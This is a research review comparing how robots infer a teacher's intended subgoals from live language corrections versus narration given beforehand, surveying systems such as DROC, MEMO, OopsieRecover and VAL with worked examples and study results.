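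The trail-mix robot did noticeably worse alone than with live correction. One possible reason is that people sometimes intervened before anything had gone wrong, because the robot couldn't put spilled nuts back. Even with live correction, the bag-packing robot finished the task at most half the time. The people correcting it presumably knew what they wanted, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the low-level policy.

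### What the high-level policy learned

Before fine-tuning, the high-level policy mostly named the ordinary steps of the task and rarely issued corrections, even though the original data contained plenty of them. After fine-tuning, it told the robot to "open the gripper wider" before trying a grasp again, or to "wiggle" when an item caught on the bag. When the robot cleaned plates, the policy more often named the left, right or bottom of the plate, and the robot wiped more of the surface.

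A teacher who wants a clean plate wants the bottom clean too, so "clean the bottom" names a subgoal she would endorse. "Wiggle" is useful only because the item got stuck. The training treats both sentences as the right output for certain images, and both can raise the success rate. Someone who read the robot's sentences as a description of the task could therefore mistake a recovery step for something the teacher wanted.

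Another test suggests that much of what the high-level policy does is respond to mistakes. The researchers replaced it with a fixed list of sentences, the best sequence from the robot's own attempts. Success fell by up to 30 per cent compared with the policy before fine-tuning, because the fixed list couldn't respond when something went wrong. A high-level policy can therefore improve a great deal by learning how its robot fails, without learning anything new about the teacher's goal.

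A higher success rate is weak evidence that a policy has learned the task's subgoal structure. Suppose one robot has learned that the bag must be open before anything goes in, and another has learned to make an opening movement at the start of every attempt. If every trial starts with a closed bag, both can succeed equally often. Starting with the bag already open would help distinguish them, because only the robot that had learned the condition would be expected to skip the opening movement.

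The wording of the sentences mattered for learning. When Shi and colleagues replaced each sentence with an arbitrary code, the robot did worse and sometimes produced unreasonable instructions. Belkhale and colleagues saw a large drop in performance when they did the same with RT-H's phrases. Because "move left" and "move left and down" are worded similarly, a policy can apply what it learns about one to the other, which arbitrary codes don't allow. This helps explain how a few hundred corrections could change a policy's behaviour in situations that nobody had corrected.

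### Training on a coach's sentences

High-level policies can also learn from a person who supplies all the steps. Besides loading the air fryer, Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 through emptying it and toasting a bagel, in attempts of up to five minutes. None of these tasks was in their robot data, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. Earlier models from the same company did very poorly under coaching because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough.

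The researchers then used the coaching sentences to fine-tune the model as a high-level policy, which receives the robot's observations, the task and the steps so far, and outputs the next step. Because it receives the earlier steps, the policy could handle a case like the salt, where recent images don't show what the robot has already done. On five new tasks, a robot guided by this policy did roughly as well as it had with a live coach, and nobody had to record new movements by remote control.

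Coaching is closer to live narration than to correction, except that the robot carries out the steps instead of the person. A coach lists the steps more completely than someone who only makes occasional corrections. But like a demonstrator who always packs the pen first, she leaves it unclear which other orders of steps she would accept. If the policy matches the coach's results, that shows it can reproduce a sequence that works, but not why she chose that sequence.

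π0.7 can also work from pictures of subgoals. A separate image model takes the current step and the camera images, and it generates pictures of how the scene should look once the step is complete. The coached robot did even better with these pictures. For "open the air fryer", such a picture would show the air fryer open, which is the state the coach wants. The image model has to fill in details she didn't mention, however, such as how far to open it and where the robot's arm should be.

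### Learning the reason and leaving the policy alone

A policy that copies corrections may fail when the scene changes. Bahety and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned a VLA with HG-DAgger on five to eight interventions per simulated task. The VLA improved in the situations where people had intervened, but not when the objects were in different positions or the robot was in a different kitchen.

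OopsieRecover doesn't retrain the VLA. A person takes over the controls, fixes the problem and describes the correction, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". She also assigns the correction to a category so that the system can combine similar ones. The takeover shows when the behaviour became unacceptable and one way to fix it, and the description gives the reason for the correction, as words do for a push in QuickLAP.

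A model trained on images and text turns this evidence into a short program that calculates a cost:

cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how badly the robot is violating the correction. The task term favours movements that still make progress on the task, and λ sets the weight of this term.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gate is 1 when the mug is within 20 centimetres of the plate, and the correction term is the mug's tilt in degrees. If the mug tilted by between 12 and 30 degrees just before the takeover, the system sets its threshold at 12, the lowest value in that period. It then checks whether the program fits what the person did. An average tilt of 20 degrees before the takeover and 4 degrees under the person's control would pass. If the model had proposed the mug's height instead, and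 the person had left the height unchanged, the program would fail and the model would have to revise it.

When the mug later tilts by more than 12 degrees near a plate, the robot samples several movements from the VLA, predicts how each would move the mug, and carries out the one with the lowest cost. The VLA doesn't change, and the correction has no effect on tasks where the gate stays at 0.

In a simulated task with a mug and a coffee machine, OopsieRecover succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts after eight corrections, compared with 28 per cent for HG-DAgger after about three times as many. On a real arm, OopsieRecover raised the average share of task stages completed from 35 to 61 per cent. In another simulated test, the system learned from a single correction to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle. When the researchers then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, it avoided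 a collision every time. However, the simulated robot could use the simulator's own physics to predict the results of its movements, which a real robot can't do.

Success in new scenes is better evidence of the teacher's intent than success in the original scene, because a copied movement would often fail in a new scene. But more than one reason for the correction may still fit the evidence. A person might want the mug upright whenever it is near a plate, or whenever it is full. If every recording showed a full mug near a plate, programs based on either reason could pass the checks. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that passing the checks doesn't guarantee that a program captures the intended correction in every situation.

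OopsieRecover would also have trouble with "open the bag first". A program could assign a high penalty to bringing the pen near a closed bag, so the robot would hold the pen back. But the robot chooses from a limited set of movements, most of which come from the VLA. If none of them started to open the bag, the robot would keep the pen away from the bag but still not open it, as the teacher had asked.

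## How are corrections stored as rules and skills for later tasks?

A robot can store a correction as text or program code instead of retraining its policy on it. For example, it might store the note "open the bag before picking anything up", which a language model reads the next time the robot packs a bag. A single correction can take effect at once, and the teacher can read the note and delete it if it is wrong.

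The difficulty is deciding a correction's scope, meaning the situations in which it should apply. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup across a table, and the teacher says "go higher" as its hand passes just above a sugar bowl. She may mean only this cup, which is full, or all cups, or every movement near the table. The robot has to choose one of these scopes either when it stores the correction or when it decides whether to reuse it.

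### Guessing the scope from common sense

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model to guess how a correction should change the list of features the robot considers when it plans a path. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds the distance to the laptop, broadens this to all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a wooden bowl. In simulated series of five corrections, with different objects each time, it learned the right preference after one or two corrections and kept it. A method that could only add features accumulated irrelevant ones and got worse.

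FLEX also learned well from corrections typed by 12 participants, but the researchers had assigned them a preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and shown them the path the robot should take. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would have chosen the broader rule themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, a teacher who wants coffee kept away from her laptop because it holds the only copy of her thesis may not care about the calculator next to it.

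Language models also tend to apply feedback too widely. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found this with text assistants given instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They had GPT-4 generate requests that the feedback covered and requests that only sounded related, then added unrelated ones. Training a model to change its answers only where the feedback applied reduced overgeneralisation by 30 per cent. Wiping the table would be a good test of whether a robot applies "go higher" too widely, because the hand is near the same table but has to stay low.

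### DROC: filing corrections by task

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, which uses GPT-4 to divide a task into steps and write code for each one. In the paper's main example, a one-armed robot has to put scissors in a closed drawer, but it reaches for the scissors first. The user says "You should open the drawer first". When the gripper then misses the handle, the user adds "Move a little bit to the right" and "a bit more".

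GPT-4 first decides whether a correction concerns the plan or a skill, the code for one step. If it concerns the plan, GPT-4 writes a new one from the correction, the current step and the old plan. If it concerns a skill, GPT-4 identifies which earlier exchange the correction depends on. "Keep going", for example, depends on the last movement, but "move right a little bit" doesn't. GPT-4 also has to choose a frame of reference. Zha and colleagues found that people usually give directions relative to the object, so "forward" at a drawer means towards the drawer.

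After each completed step or plan, GPT-4 extracts any information from the log that might be useful again. DROC stores this information under the name of the task.

| What DROC stores | Example | When it can be reused |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of the robot | It can grasp only one thing at a time | Any task |
| A user's preference | Milk rather than Coke | Any task |
| A constraint on the task | Scissors can't go in a full drawer | Tasks with a similar meaning |
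| Details of a skill | Gripper position, pulling distance | Similar tasks with similar-looking objects |

To find skill details, GPT-4 picks earlier tasks with a similar meaning, and an image model then finds the one whose object looks most similar. Both checks are needed because the instruction "open the drawer" doesn't show whether the drawer has a knob or a horizontal handle.

DROC can learn from the correction "You should open the drawer first" that the robot has only one arm. This guess at the reason for the correction could help with other tasks, such as opening a bag before picking up a pen. But the reason is about the robot, and the teacher might not mind which step came first if it had a second arm.

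The researchers tested DROC on five skills with a real robot arm. In the first round, it needed fewer than half as many corrections as Code as Policies, an earlier system that treats each correction as a new instruction and stores nothing. After two rounds, it needed few or none, even though the researchers changed the objects or their positions between rounds. However, three of the authors gave the corrections, and they presumably knew what kinds of sentence worked.

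The researchers also tested whether a correction to one plan helped with a related task. When the lesson was a user's preference, DROC needed 0.5 further corrections on average, compared with 1 for a version that simply reused saved plans. When the lesson was common sense, such as keeping similar clothes together, the averages were 0 and 1.5. Each scenario had only three trials.

### MEMO: pooling corrections from many people

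Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, describe MEMO, which collects many people's corrections in a shared "skillbook". A language model chooses the next subtask, such as opening a toaster, and writes code for it. The skillbook grows in four steps:

1. When someone interrupts, the language model paraphrases the correction and removes details that are too specific. An instruction to move to certain coordinates to grab a handle becomes "move to the door handle".
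2. MEMO files the paraphrase under the current action and object, such as "open" and "toaster". If the language model sees a wider lesson, it adds a general entry that isn't tied to either.
3. When a subtask succeeds, the language model turns its code into a template by replacing fixed positions with variables.
4. Later, while the robot isn't working, the language model condenses entries that share an action and object. Any matching code template guides this clustering, and 50 remarks about doors might become a handful.

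Before writing code for a new subtask, MEMO scores each entry by how well its action and object match the new ones:

score = (λ₁ × action similarity + λ₂ × object similarity) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

Suppose the skillbook has an entry for carrying a cup and the robot is about to carry a plate. In this invented example, the action similarity is 1 and the object similarity is 0.4. With equal weights the score is 0.7, and if the action weight λ₁ is three times the object weight λ₂, it is 0.85. The weights, which engineers choose before teaching begins, therefore affect how readily the robot applies a correction to other objects.

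Twenty people gave 224 pieces of feedback on 20 simulated tasks over about 12 hours. Christie and colleagues then tested the robot in simulation on five new tasks for which it had received no feedback. MEMO succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts, and the next-best method in 42 per cent. That method was evidently MEMO without clustering, since the paper reports that clustering added 36 percentage points. At pouring from a can, clustering raised success from 40 to 100 per cent. Without it, the robot retrieved irrelevant feedback and did worse than several simpler systems, so collecting more corrections can worsen a robot's performance.

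The paper gives conflicting figures for DROC-V, a version of DROC that received the same feedback. The text gives 28 per cent for DROC-V and 40 per cent for a system with no stored feedback, but a figure caption gives 40 per cent for DROC-V. The caption is probably right, because another caption gives about 30 per cent for an empty skillbook. If DROC-V had scored 28 per cent, it would have done worse with stored corrections than without them. MEMO scored far above both figures.

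Christie and colleagues then tried the same five tasks on a real arm, with the skillbook from simulation. Each method had five attempts per task, and people could give up to five corrections in each attempt. This table shows the success rates, with the average number of corrections in brackets:

| Task | MEMO | MEMO without clustering | DROC-V | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the apple on the table | 100% (0.2) | 100% (0.6) | 80% (1.4) | 20% |
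| Pour the can | 100% (0.2) | 100% (1.2) | 60% (1.8) | 20% |
| Close the bottle | 100% (1.0) | 100% (2.0) | 80% (2.2) | 0% |
| Empty the cabinet | 80% (2.8) | 80% (3.2) | 60% (3.8) | 0% |
| Put the food in the oven | 60% (3.4) | 40% (4.0) | 20% (4.6) | 20% |
| Overall | 88% (1.52) | 84% (2.2) | 60% (2.76) | 12% |

With live help available, clustering changed the result by only one success in 25 attempts, but it reduced corrections by almost a third. The VLA, π0.5, did badly even though it had trained on demonstrations of all 25 tasks, including these five.

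### "Go higher" in both systems

The two designs would probably store different things if the teacher said "go higher" as the cup passed over the sugar bowl.

DROC would probably treat this as a correction to a skill. It would raise the hand by an amount based on the cup's size, and later store a carrying height under a name like "move the cup to the tray". It could reuse that height for a mug, which would be a mistake if the mug had to pass under a low shelf. It probably wouldn't retrieve the height for "put the spoon in the drawer", so the hand might skim the sugar bowl again. If GPT-4 classified the correction as a preference for carrying things high, DROC could apply it to any task, including wiping the table.

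MEMO might store "lift the cup clear of objects in its path" under "carry" and "cup", along with a general entry such as "keep a safe height above the table". The first would transfer well to mugs. The second could also be retrieved when the robot has to wipe the table, although the language model might correctly ignore it. The teacher may have made the correction only because the cup was full, but neither system would record that unless the language model included it.

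"Open the bag first" suits DROC better than MEMO, because DROC sends corrections about the plan to its planner. MEMO chooses a subtask before it looks for feedback on that subtask. According to the prompts published by Christie and colleagues, it also links a correction to the action that the person interrupted. MEMO would therefore probably store this correction under picking up the pen, and retrieve it only after deciding to pick up the pen again.

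### Letting the teacher or the note set the scope

A robot can also show the teacher what it has understood before it acts. In the system that Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Sandbox*, describe, a user asks the robot to pack candy in a gift bag. The robot has no skill called "pack", so it asks what the word means. The user tells it to pick up the candy, go above the bag and drop it, and a language model stores:

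pack(object) = pick up object, go to gift bag, release

The candy is now a variable and the gift bag is fixed, so the robot can pack a toy car, but only into the gift bag. The user sees each plan on a screen and confirms it, so she has a chance to notice if the robot has learned the wrong meaning of "pack". Because she is answering a question rather than objecting to something the robot did, her answer is closer to narration than to correction.

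Eight people without robotics expertise used this system and two more limited versions to assemble gift bags, for a total of 23 hours. They taught it 17 new behaviours like "pack". The full system needed 22.1 per cent less supervision than the limited versions and had 67.1 per cent fewer failures. But users also taught it by clicking on objects in a camera image, and Grannen and colleagues conclude that language alone is not enough to teach new behaviours.

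A stored correction can also state when it applies. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) use the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a robot's program and to turn each correction into a skill with a "When to use" section. One correction was to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go while it was high enough to fall. The resulting skill applies to placing any object on a shelf, table or tray whose exact height is uncertain. The robot lowers the object by up to 25 centimetres, stops when it detects a force of 5 newtons, and only then opens its gripper.

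This system loads every stored skill each time it writes a program, so the scope of a correction depends on how the language model interprets "When to use". Loading every skill is practical when there are only a few, but with hundreds, the system could have the same trouble with irrelevant advice as MEMO without clustering.

On eight real tasks, the programs succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts after up to five rounds of expert corrections, compared with 38 per cent when a model wrote the corrections. In a separate study, six people taught the robot to place a cup upright on a table and then a pasta box upright on a shelf. With the skills from the first task, the robot needed 0.83 corrections per trial instead of 4.67. It succeeded at the second task without new corrections for four of the six people, compared with none when it had no stored skills. Both failures were among the three people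 who had given only one correction on the first task. If a grasp succeeds by luck, nobody corrects it, and the robot stores nothing that would help when a similar grasp fails.

A note can also include the evidence for it. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, store each lesson with the conditions in which it applies, the events that support it and its known limits. If a lesson conflicts with what the robot sees, it goes by what it sees. These lessons come from the robot's own attempts, but the format would suit corrections too. If the robot stored "go higher" with a record that it came from one remark about a full cup, it would have a reason not to apply the correction everywhere.

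### Agreement and success as evidence of intent

When several people independently tell a robot to turn a handle further, the correction is unlikely to be one person's quirk, so pooled corrections can support a general rule that one teacher's remark cannot. But MEMO's participants were not fully independent. Each continued where the last had stopped, with a robot that was already using the earlier feedback. If the robot followed an early correction, later participants had no chance to show whether they would have made it themselves.

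Success is a weaker guide to what a teacher meant. Suppose one teacher tells the robot to carry the cup over the sugar bowl, and another tells it to go around the bowl because the cup might drip. The robot goes over the bowl and delivers the cup, and the code becomes a template. Christie and colleagues say that clustering removes feedback that disagrees with such templates, so the second teacher's preference could be lost, even though the template shows only that the other route gets the cup to the tray. However, their published prompt for condensing entries tells the language model to keep every "do" and "don't", so the conflict might survive in practice.

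MEMO's main prompt counts code as successful if the user doesn't interrupt. A teacher who misses a mistake, or lets it pass because the robot is improving, would therefore help create a template that the robot later uses to judge other people's corrections.

Neither system retrieves corrections based on who gave them. DROC can apply a preference to any task, which makes sense with a single user, but in a shared kitchen it might serve everyone milk because one person dislikes Coke. A robot could store each preference with the teacher's name and pool only the corrections about how to make a movement work. It would lose little, since people differ much more about drinks than about how to turn a handle.

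## Do corrections reveal subgoals better than narration given beforehand?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. In a fair test, the same teachers would describe a task beforehand and also correct a robot as it did the task. Researchers would need to establish the teachers' intended subgoal structure separately, then compare it with the subgoals a robot could infer from the descriptions and from the corrections. The existing evidence is indirect, and it favours corrections for some kinds of information and narration for others.

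In the tower-building example, the same sentence gave the right rule a probability of 0.53 before a mistake and 0.98 after one. This favours corrections when single sentences are compared, but upfront narration covers the whole task, while corrections cover only what goes wrong.

### Finding out what the teacher had in mind

Researchers could assign each teacher an intent so that they know the right answer. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* did this by telling people which preference to correct towards. However, a teacher who has just read a list of subgoals can recite it, so narration would look better at revealing subgoals than it usually is.

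A list of subtasks written by researchers may not match how teachers divide the task. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), 16 people taught a robot a long task and marked the points where one part ended and the next began. One person marked seven points and skipped three that were on the researchers' list. That person may have overlooked those three subgoals or thought of them as parts of larger ones.

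Asking teachers afterwards has a different problem. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which writing essays against their own opinions changed people's minds. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants gave their new opinion. Similarly, a teacher who has watched a robot open a bag very wide might come to believe she had always wanted it that wide.

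It might work better to show teachers recordings of the task done in various ways, some with a step missing or two steps swapped, and ask which they would accept. Half the teachers should also correct the robot before they narrate, because doing either one first could remind them of steps to mention in the other.

### Soccer players who narrated and then corrected

*Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a fair test. Twenty experienced soccer players each taught a tactic to a virtual player while wearing a mixed-reality headset. They acted it out twice and explained it as they went, so their narration was closer to live than upfront. One tactic was to lure a defender aside so that a teammate could score.

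A model trained on images and text turned each player's recordings into a program. The player saw the program as a flow diagram, with actions as boxes and conditions as arrows, and could correct it once. The player then watched the virtual player carry it out and could correct it once more. At the end, each player sketched the diagram they had intended, and the researchers calculated:

completeness = (matching boxes + matching arrows) / (all boxes + all arrows in the sketch)

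For example, if the sketch had six boxes and five arrows, and the program matched five boxes and three arrows, its completeness would be 8/11, or 73 per cent.

Before any corrections, the programs were 77 per cent complete on average. Corrections raised completeness by 17 percentage points among the 12 players in that analysis, which was statistically significant. The players also scored the virtual player's behaviour against a checklist, and that score rose by 7 points from 70 per cent, which could be due to chance. Neither measure improved for seven of the 20 players.

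The narrated demonstrations therefore supplied most of the structure, and the corrections added a useful part of what was missing. But this doesn't show that narration is the better source, because the players always narrated first and most gave only one round of corrections. They had also read the checklist before they began, which presumably made their narration more thorough than usual.

Other features of the study could have made the corrections look better than they were. The players sketched their intended diagrams after seeing the program both before and after correction, so the corrected version may have influenced the sketch. The completeness score also ignores extra steps, so a program could score 100 per cent and still contain recovery subgoals that the player never wanted.

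### The same subgoals, all at once or one at a time

If a computer plays the teacher, researchers know exactly what the teacher's goal is. In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated agent this way in a six-room building. A typical instruction was to move a green triangle to a green square. The agent couldn't see through closed doors, so it couldn't tell from the instruction where to go. To finish the task, it had to reach five subgoals: enter the blue room, pick up the triangle, leave the room, enter the purple room and go to the square.

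One agent received only the instruction, and another received all five subgoals beforehand. A third received the instruction and, after each attempt, a correction naming the first subgoal it had failed to reach. The researchers also tested a gripper that had to push a block to a target. Its corrections were sentences such as "move a little left", and the full information given beforehand included the target's exact coordinates.

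The table shows the average share of subgoals completed in the building and how much of the distance to the target the block had covered.

| What the agent received | Building | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 7.5% | 64% |
| Full information beforehand | 73% | 96% |
| Instruction and one correction | 46% | 80% |
| Instruction and three corrections | 73% | 85% |
| Instruction and five corrections | 82% | 90% |

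In the building, three corrections worked as well as the full list, and five worked better, even though the corrections named only subgoals that were on the list. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that learning what to change from a correction may be easier for an agent than turning a long list into behaviour. The corrected agent could also draw on a record of its earlier attempts, but this explains only part of the difference, because the agent still completed 77 per cent of the subgoals when the researchers hid that record.

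The content of the corrections mattered greatly. The agent completed 9 per cent of the subgoals after five corrections that said only whether it was right or wrong, such as "you are in the wrong room", and 56 per cent when the corrections gave only a compass direction. In block pushing, giving the full information beforehand worked best, but this requires exact coordinates, which people can rarely provide.

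These results are better evidence about how learners use information than about how teachers reveal it. A program produced the corrections from the same list of subgoals that the other agent received beforehand. A human teacher might forget a subgoal when describing the task or fail to notice one that the agent had missed, but the program couldn't. The networks were also small by current standards, and newer models would probably follow a list of five steps much better.

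Chen and colleagues used human teachers when they compared robot programs written from an instruction alone with programs improved by corrections. However, their system generated its own list of subgoals and asked for a correction only when a check on one of them failed. The teachers could explain how to reach a subgoal on the list but had little chance to add one that was missing.

### What people leave out

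Experts often leave out steps when they describe something they do well. Cognitive task analysis is a set of interview methods for drawing out those steps. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined three experts who taught an emergency procedure in which a surgeon cuts an opening in the throat so the patient can breathe. The researchers compared what the experts said with a list of steps compiled from interviews with three other surgeons.

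The experts left out 51 per cent of the action steps and 73 per cent of the decisions on the list. They explained how to do an action only 13 per cent of the time. In interviews, they described 44 per cent of the steps without prompting and 66 per cent with it. This suggests that a robot could get a fuller description by asking good questions, without making mistakes first, though the experts still left out about a third of the steps when prompted.

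With only three experts, these percentages are rough. The list also came from other surgeons, so the teacher may have done some of the missing steps differently or considered them unnecessary.

Still, a fuller description does seem to help learners. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and trainee surgeons to two versions of a course on the same procedure. One version used material from interviews with six experts, and the other was the usual course. On a 19-point checklist, the group taught with the interview material averaged 17.75 and the group that took the usual course averaged 15.14.

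Both groups had guided practice with feedback, so a short period of correction didn't make up for the thinner description. But the comparison is imperfect because the groups had different instructors, and only the first had a checklist of steps to use while practising.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offer an explanation for these omissions. They argue that people can reliably report what they are paying attention to or remember paying attention to. With practice, the intermediate steps of a routine stop needing attention, so people have nothing to report about them and have to guess if asked.

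Corrections have an advantage over narration given beforehand because people can more easily report what has their attention. Someone who has packed hundreds of bags may not think to mention that the bag must be open, but when the robot pushes a pen against a closed one, she can easily say what is wrong. This is an inference from Ericsson and Simon's theory, since they studied people reporting on their own thinking, not people correcting someone else.

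In Kim and colleagues' study, a player who was luring a defender to the side of the field stayed close to the teammate with the ball, but said only to "move around here". The resulting program allowed the virtual player to go anywhere on that side, even far from the teammate. Someone who saw the virtual player run too far away would have a reason to mention that it should stay close.

In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), language counts as most informative when it both comments on past actions and guides future ones. A correction such as "No, open the bag first" does both, but narration given beforehand can't comment on actions the robot hasn't taken yet.

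Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explaining their own judgements often rely on a plausible theory rather than direct knowledge of what caused those judgements. This is grounds for caution about the reasons a teacher gives, whether in a correction or in narration beforehand. If a teacher corrects a robot by saying "open the bag first, or the pen will tear it", her words are stronger evidence that she wants the bag open than that tearing is the reason.

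The high-level policy of Shi and colleagues did better than a fixed sequence of steps, but that sequence came from the robot's own attempts, not from a teacher's description. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against narration than it might seem. Even a perfect description of the intended task would have left out the recovery steps that the robot needed.

### What a description covers

Upfront narration can include steps the robot would have done correctly anyway, which a teacher has no reason to correct. It can also show how steps group together. *VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2023) describes a system that learns these groupings by asking questions.

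If a user tells VAL to cook an onion and it hasn't been taught how, it asks "How do I cook an onion?" The user might say to get an onion, put it in the pot and turn the pot on. A language model splits the answer into steps, puts them in order and matches each one to an action VAL already has. If VAL has no action for getting an onion, it asks how to do that. The questions continue until every step is broken down into actions VAL can perform. At the start, these are only moving to an object and pressing the space bar.

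The result is a tree called a hierarchical task network, with "cook an onion" at the top, "get an onion" below it, and "go to the onion" and "press space" below that. A robot would need many corrections to build such a tree, because a correction like "open the bag first" identifies one step and its position but not the larger step it belongs to.

Twelve people tried to teach VAL to make onion soup in a video game. Nine got it to complete all five stages, from picking up the onion to delivering the soup. Two got it to cook the soup but not to serve it, and one made no progress. The software crashed for two of these three. Users approved 93 per cent of the ways VAL split their sentences into steps, and 81 per cent of its choices about which details of a new action could vary.

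However, these users got feedback as they narrated. VAL performed each action in the game as soon as it learned it, so they could see when something had gone wrong. Ten of the 12 used the undo button, a median of six times. The users were also experienced programmers who had just completed a tutorial on making the soup, so they probably described it more systematically than most people would.

The tree may also reflect VAL's vocabulary as much as the user's intent. VAL asks how to do something only if it can't already do it, and one participant thought it required too much detail. The robot that Mohan and colleagues taught to store a cylinder similarly asked for the goal and then for the next action. Both systems need the user to supply steps that she may not think of as separate subgoals. Lawley and MacLellan measured whether the soup got made, but not whether the tree matched how users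 thought about making it.

The quality of narration also varies a lot between people. Ten soccer players had programs that scored over 80 per cent on either of Kim and colleagues' measures. Nine of them had explained the purpose of their actions, and seven had described what to do if things turned out differently. Someone who says "open the bag so that the sponge fits, and if it sags, open it again" has stated the subgoal separately from the recovery. A robot could ask the teacher for both the subgoal and the recovery before it starts.

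### Speaking for now or for later

What people say also depends on how long they expect to keep supervising. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied this in *How to talk so AI will learn*, using mushroom picking as an example. A guide can give an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick, or a description, such as how good or bad blue mushrooms are. An instruction is useful only where that mushroom is available, whereas a description also helps elsewhere.

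They model a helpful speaker as choosing the sentence with the highest value U:

U = (1/H) × value now + (1 − 1/H) × average value later

H is the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the sentence. If H is 1, only the present choice matters. As H grows, later choices matter more.

The same trade-off could apply to the bag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruction "open the bag" is worth 3 points for the robot's current choice but an average of only 1 for each later choice, because the next bag may already be open. The general rule "nothing goes in until the bag is open" takes longer to say and is worth 2 points for every choice. If the robot will make only one choice, the instruction is better, by 3 points to 2. If it will make five, the rule is better, because the instruction averages only (3 + 4 × 1)/5 = 1.4 points per choice.

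In simulations, Sumers and colleagues found that instructions worked best when the listener would make few choices, and descriptions when it would make many. In an experiment with people, their model predicted what speakers would say. A listener that reasoned about why the speaker had chosen a sentence could also work out which features the speaker valued.

Corrections tend to be about the present choice, because something has just gone wrong and the teacher is there to see it. We should therefore expect more one-off instructions among corrections and more general rules in upfront narration. But a teacher who is about to leave the room might correct with a rule, and one who plans to stay might narrate only the next step. Information about how long the teacher planned to stay could help a robot infer whether "open the bag" was meant to apply only once.

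The mushroom task involves separate choices with no sequence, so it doesn't show how well either kind of sentence conveys subgoals or their order.

### Better robots attract fewer corrections

A teacher can correct a subgoal only if the robot gets it wrong while she is watching. If each subgoal fails independently with probability f in each run, the share that fails at least once in n runs is, on average:

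share exposed to correction = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The teacher's corrections reveal less about the whole task as the robot improves. If a robot fails at each subgoal 20 per cent of the time, five runs expose 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, of the subgoals. If it fails 2 per cent of the time, five runs expose only about 10 per cent. To expose 90 per cent, the teacher would have to watch 11 runs of the first robot but 114 of the second.

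Even these figures are optimistic. If the teacher notices only half of the failures, she can correct 41 per cent of the subgoals over five runs of the weaker robot, instead of 67 per cent. And if each run ends at the first failure, the robot rarely reaches the later steps. In a task with ten subgoals, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of failing at the last one at least once in five runs.

Most failures also don't lead the teacher to name a subgoal. If the robot grasps the pen badly, she will say "a bit left". In Kwon and colleagues' simulated tests, only roughly one failure in 20 concerned the plan. At that rate, five runs of the weaker robot would prompt a correction about the plan for only about 5 per cent of the subgoals.

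Real failures are also unlikely to be independent. A robot that has misunderstood one step may get it wrong every time, in which case a single run is enough to expose the problem. If it always gets the other steps right, more runs reveal nothing further about them. For example, if one subgoal in five always fails and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 20 per cent, but the teacher will only ever correct a fifth of the subgoals.

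The teacher's silence about the other steps doesn't show whether she requires them. This matters only when the task or setting changes. For example, if a robot has always opened the bag first and the teacher has never commented on it, the robot may be unable to infer whether it can skip that step when it packs a rigid box with a lid.

One remedy is for the robot to make mistakes on purpose. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* used planned errors to help collect thousands of corrections. A home robot could occasionally try a different order to see whether anyone objected, but that would be irritating, and unsafe around hot water. Asking "Does the bag have to be open first?" would usually be easier.

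Narration also helps direct corrections to where they are most useful. Suppose a teacher describes half of the subgoals, and the robot fails each of the others in 60 per cent of runs. Five runs would expose 99 per cent of the missing subgoals. The robot would probably make fewer mistakes on the subgoals she described, so more of her corrections would concern the ones she left out.

### Starting from narration and updating on corrections

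Neither source is better for everything. The table gives a judgement based on the indirect evidence, and a fair test could change it.

| Kind of information | More useful source | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints the teacher leaves out | Corrections | A violation draws her attention to them |
| Order of steps | Narration for the sequence, corrections for which parts of it matter | People have to mention steps in some order, even if they don't care about it |
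| Grouping of steps | Narration | A correction usually names one step |
| Preferences | Narration for those she is aware of, corrections for the rest | Some become clear to her only when she sees the result |

A robot can combine narration and corrections with Bayes' rule, using narration to set the prior and corrections to update it. Suppose the teacher says beforehand that the pen goes in, then the tape holder, then the sponge. She might have chosen that order because it matters, or only because she had to pick some order. To use invented numbers, say she would mention the tape holder before the sponge 90 per cent of the time if their order mattered to her, and 50 per cent of the time if it didn't. If the robot started at even odds, her narration would raise the probability that their order matters from 0.50 to 0.64.

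The robot then reaches for the sponge before the tape holder. As in the earlier example, we assume she would say "no, tape first" 80 per cent of the time if she cared about the order and 10 per cent of the time if she didn't. If she says it, the probability that the order matters rises from 0.64 to 0.94. If she watches and says nothing, it falls to 0.29, and the robot can treat that part of her description as optional.

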